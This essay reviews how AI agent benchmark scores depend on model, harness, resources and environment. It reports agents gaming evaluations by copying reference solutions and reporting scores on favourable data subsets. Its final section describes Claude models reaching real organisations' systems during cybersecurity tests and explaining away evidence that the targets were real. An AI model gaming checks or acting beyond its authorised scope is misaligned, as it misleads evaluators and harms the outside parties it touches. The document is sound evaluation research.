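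Language models reviewed 3,810 passing trials on five benchmarks for violations. The table shows the share of passed tasks with at least one violation. This share was highest on SWE-Bench Pro, where most violations involved copying a reference solution left where the agent could access it.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
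| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The fall in the newest models is partly due to how the rate is calculated. A model that stops copying the answer to a task may fail it, and the task is then left out of the comparison. This explains only a small part of the difference, because Fable 5 still had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. A bigger uncertainty is that agents didn't have the same access to the internet or to a project's history in every trial, so Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newer models are better behaved.

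Other audits measured different things, so their rates aren't comparable with these. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when told to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks, passed 409 of them (22%) without solving them. This rate shows how many of the tests are vulnerable, but not how often an agent would take a shortcut without being told to.

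Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, set a stricter standard. To count as trusted, a pass had to meet four conditions:

- The benchmark's own grader reaches the same result again.
- The answer can be traced to work the agent did.
- The agent's report of its work contains no serious false claim.
- Five repeated runs all give a similar score.

Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, met all four conditions, compared with 42.2% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench. Not all of the rejected passes involved cheating. The most common reason for rejecting a Terminal-Bench pass was that the result changed when the agent tried again. A pass was also rejected if nobody could rerun its grader.

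Repairing a vulnerable task can take several attempts. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected material, and replaying the agent's recorded actions no longer worked. But in one of seven new trials, an agent found another copy of the material. The researchers recommend testing every repair with fresh agents and auditing any new passes.

A more thorough remedy is to stop agents from scoring their own work. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks. In a pilot study, agents worked with the original research code and reported their own scores. Severe gaming occurred in 5 of 12 tasks, such as reporting results on only a favourable part of the test data. Zhong and colleagues note that this was not necessarily malicious, because the original code often lacked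 clear scoring rules. For the main study, they standardised the tasks, withheld the test data, and had one separate agent calculate the scores and another inspect the transcripts. The audits found no gaming in any run, and on every benchmark at least one agent still beat the best published result.

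## Does an agent's score measure the model, its software or its surroundings?

Even when a grader judges every trial correctly, someone still has to decide what the score describes. If a program sorts 95 lists out of 100 correctly, the score belongs to the program, because its code and the list determine the output. A booking agent's score depends on more than the language model inside it. Guo and colleagues define such an agent as a model plus a harness, and besides passing on observations and actions, the harness decides what the model remembers and when it stops. The result also depends on the time and money allowed and on the website. It is a score for a combination:

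R(model, harness, budget, environment).

Anthropic's guide says that an evaluation of "an agent" covers the harness and the model working together. In extreme cases, all the skill comes from the environment, as in Wegner's example of a non-player who relays moves between two chess masters.

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue on philosophical grounds that the disposition to succeed at a task belongs to an agent in its context, just as the ability to light a bulb belongs to a battery, a wire and a socket only together. This is compatible with measuring how much a better part would improve performance. An evaluator can do so by changing that part and keeping the rest the same.

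### Same model, different harness

Published scores for the same model can differ widely. The first two rows below come from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and the other two come from Guo and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Model | Weaker harness | Stronger harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% |
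| WebArena | Gemini 3 Pro | 51.2% | 71.6% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 19.2% | 54.6% |

On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models run in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. Changing the harness raised Opus 4.5's score by about twice that much. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model.

Most such comparisons rest on single runs, though, and some harnesses are poorly connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It also points out that nobody had checked whether a new harness changes results more than rerunning the old one does.

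They made that comparison with seven models in three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They counted how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs.

| What changed between the runs | Median share of tasks with a different result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

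No harness was best for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in each of the three harnesses. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were at most 5 points.

Some pairings did matter. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. This ended 34 trials, and all but one failed. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 trials and prompted the model to continue.

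An effect that depends on the pairing is called an interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, separates it from the other effects by writing each score as

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

Liu and Han's results for two models on the 45 hard tasks illustrate this. Each entry is the number of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

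| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 | 27 |

Switching to OpenCode raises the number of tasks solved by 1.75 on average, but the DeepSeek model gains 6.5 tasks and the other model loses 3. Measured from the overall average of 18.125 tasks, the DeepSeek model adds 5.625 and OpenCode adds 0.875, half the average difference between the harnesses. If these effects were additive, DeepSeek with OpenCode would solve 24.625 tasks. It solved 27, so the interaction between model and harness adds another 2.375 tasks, more than OpenCode's own effect.

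Zhang and colleagues' findings conflict less with Liu and Han's than they seem to. A harness poorly suited to the model or benchmark can lower a score by dozens of points, but the choice among good harnesses usually matters little. The models Liu and Han compared also differ widely in strength, so their results don't directly test Zhang and colleagues' claim about nearly equal models.

### Same harness, different model

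Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 command-line tasks for agents, lists each score by model and harness. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 33.8% with Claude Fable 5, 21.1% with Claude Opus 4.8, 14.6% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.1% with GLM 5.2. In OpenAI's harness, Codex, the three GPT-5.6 models scored 34.4%, 20.8% and 14.3%. These gaps between models are much larger than most gaps between good harnesses. But the top two entries, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, differ in both model and harness, so their 0.6-point gap is not evidence that either model is better.

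Across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* estimated that the range of scores from the weakest model to the strongest was 5.2 times the range among harnesses. On *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the test of long professional tasks, the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points, while those of one model in five harnesses spanned 4.9. Such ratios depend on which models and harnesses the evaluator includes, because adding a very weak model or a badly connected harness widens the corresponding range.

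### Time, memory and the internet

Computing resources can change a score even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the least and most resources. If a program is killed for using too much memory, the trial counts as a failure, however good the agent's plan was.

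Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore gives every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Under its version numbering, resources are part of the task. If the maintainers change the agent's time, memory, tools or instructions, everyone has to run the trials again, but if they change only the grader, they can regrade the old trials.

Internet access can matter even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original repair from the web in 71% of trials, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, compared its standard set-up for one programming benchmark with a stricter one that blocked most web access and hid the projects' history. The scores differed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8. Part of the newer model's advantage in the standard set-up may have come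 from looking up answers.

Two harnesses can also get the same score at different costs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid about three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. A strict spending limit could therefore favour one harness over another, even if neither looks better without a limit.

### The whole company or nine files

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) changed only the surroundings. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records, including its documents, jobs and permissions. Two experts with over ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as auditing a supplier's change. Each expert also picked a small set of files for every task, as the designers of such tests usually do.

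In one condition, the agent could see everything that an employee in that job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files. In the other, it saw only the files that one expert had selected, a median of nine. Each of three agents attempted each task eight times, four times in the first condition and twice with each expert's selection, making 192 runs in all. The tasks had 72 criteria in total, so each condition produced 864 verdicts.

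| | Whole company | Experts' selections |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Failures in which it never reached the evidence | 175 | 63 |

The first expert's environments raised the pass rate by 9.1 percentage points and the second's by 8.2. Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both conditions, so the experts seem to have helped mainly by doing the searching. A short calculation is consistent with this. In the whole company, agents passed 84.2% of criteria when they had read the evidence and about 23% when they hadn't. If they had found it 90.4% of the time, they would have passed 0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23%, or about 78%, slightly more than they did with the experts' files.

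Removing the search also changed the gaps between agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when the agents had to search the whole company, but by only 7.7 when they were given the experts' selections. Each model ran in a different harness, so these gaps are between combinations of model and harness, not between models alone. On one task, the selections lowered the pass rate by 13 points, possibly because the experts had left out records that explained the evidence.

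Hua and Lian also report that switching from one expert's environment to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average. They attribute this to the experts' different choices, but some of it must be chance, because the largest difference, 13.3 points, was on a task for which both experts had picked the same files. The main result is firmer, although it comes from only eight tasks in one company. The 95% interval for the overall gain is also wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points. Nothing in the company changed during a run, so the experiment measures how well agents search but provides little evidence of how they react to events.

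### What should a score describe?

One response is to standardise everything except the model, as in a controlled experiment. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) ran 15 models in the same harness, so no model could gain from having a better one. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 37 of 77. Thórisson and colleagues similarly want the task and environment held constant when systems are compared. Standardising gives a developer the clearest evidence of whether a new model is an improvement.

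But a shared harness may favor some models over others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on transcripts from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on rules of conduct for banks. One of them ranked first when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% of cases correct) and last when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the exact order is uncertain, but the two harnesses would have given very different impressions of that model.

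The case for scoring the whole system is that nobody uses a bare model to book a flight. A customer buys an agent with its tools and instructions, and a score for that package describes something the customer can actually use. It also gives harness developers credit for their work. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for pairs of model and agent software, because the software can make a difference to performance. The drawback is that the package keeps changing. According to Liu and Han, popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, and an evaluator can't retest each one. (They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant improvement, so an old score may remain useful for a while.)

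Varying the surroundings and reporting the spread of scores seems the best approach when an agent will work in places its evaluators have never seen. An agent that scores 70% in every company is safer to buy than one that scores 95% in some and 45% in others, even if their averages are equal. Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to test a grid of models and harnesses and report how often the ranking reverses. Hua and Lian want evaluators to have a second person build the environment, if they have the resources.

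Evaluators often can't test every model in every harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, and running each combination once takes 19,180 trials. *WorkWorlds* cost about $18,000 for eight tasks. The measured differences also depend on which models and harnesses are included. When *Harness-Bench* left out one model, its estimate of how well another model suited a harness called Goose fell from 4.6 points to 1.9.

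The choice should depend on what the person reading the score can still change. A travel company that has built its own harness and needs a model should keep that harness fixed and try several models in it. If it is buying a finished agent, it should test the whole product on its own booking site. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most anyone could get a model to do has to try several harnesses and generous budgets. The highest score should get the most attention, because a failure in one harness is weak evidence that the model would fail in all of them. Every report should name the model version, harness, tools, time limits and rules for retries, as Guo and colleagues recommend. If it credits a gain to a harness, it should also show how much the score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly.

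### Where does the environment end?

An evaluator can't hold the surroundings fixed without knowing what they are. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and by September it had found four such incidents. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

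The models were acting in a larger environment than the designers had specified. If the environment is everything an agent interacts with, it included those organisations' computers as soon as a model reached them, regardless of the instructions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. It also said that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Anthropic later concluded, in its September assessment, that the models had also misbehaved by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly.

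For part of the evidence, researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered information. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. Those rates are hard to apply to real systems because the models that did harm said they believed, correctly, that the situation was fake.

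So the open connection made the harm possible, and the choice of model affected how likely it was. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation isn't an option for tasks that need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions.

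A task specification therefore has to state what the agent may affect, as well as what it can reach. The instructions should set out these limits, the network should enforce them where possible, and the grader should check for effects beyond them. For example, a booking agent with access to a traveller's email may need to read a confirmation code, but it should not reset the traveller's other passwords. The specification also has to define success for cases where there is no permitted way to finish. Anthropic has added a test of this kind to its pre-release checks, and some of its training tasks reward the agent only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone.
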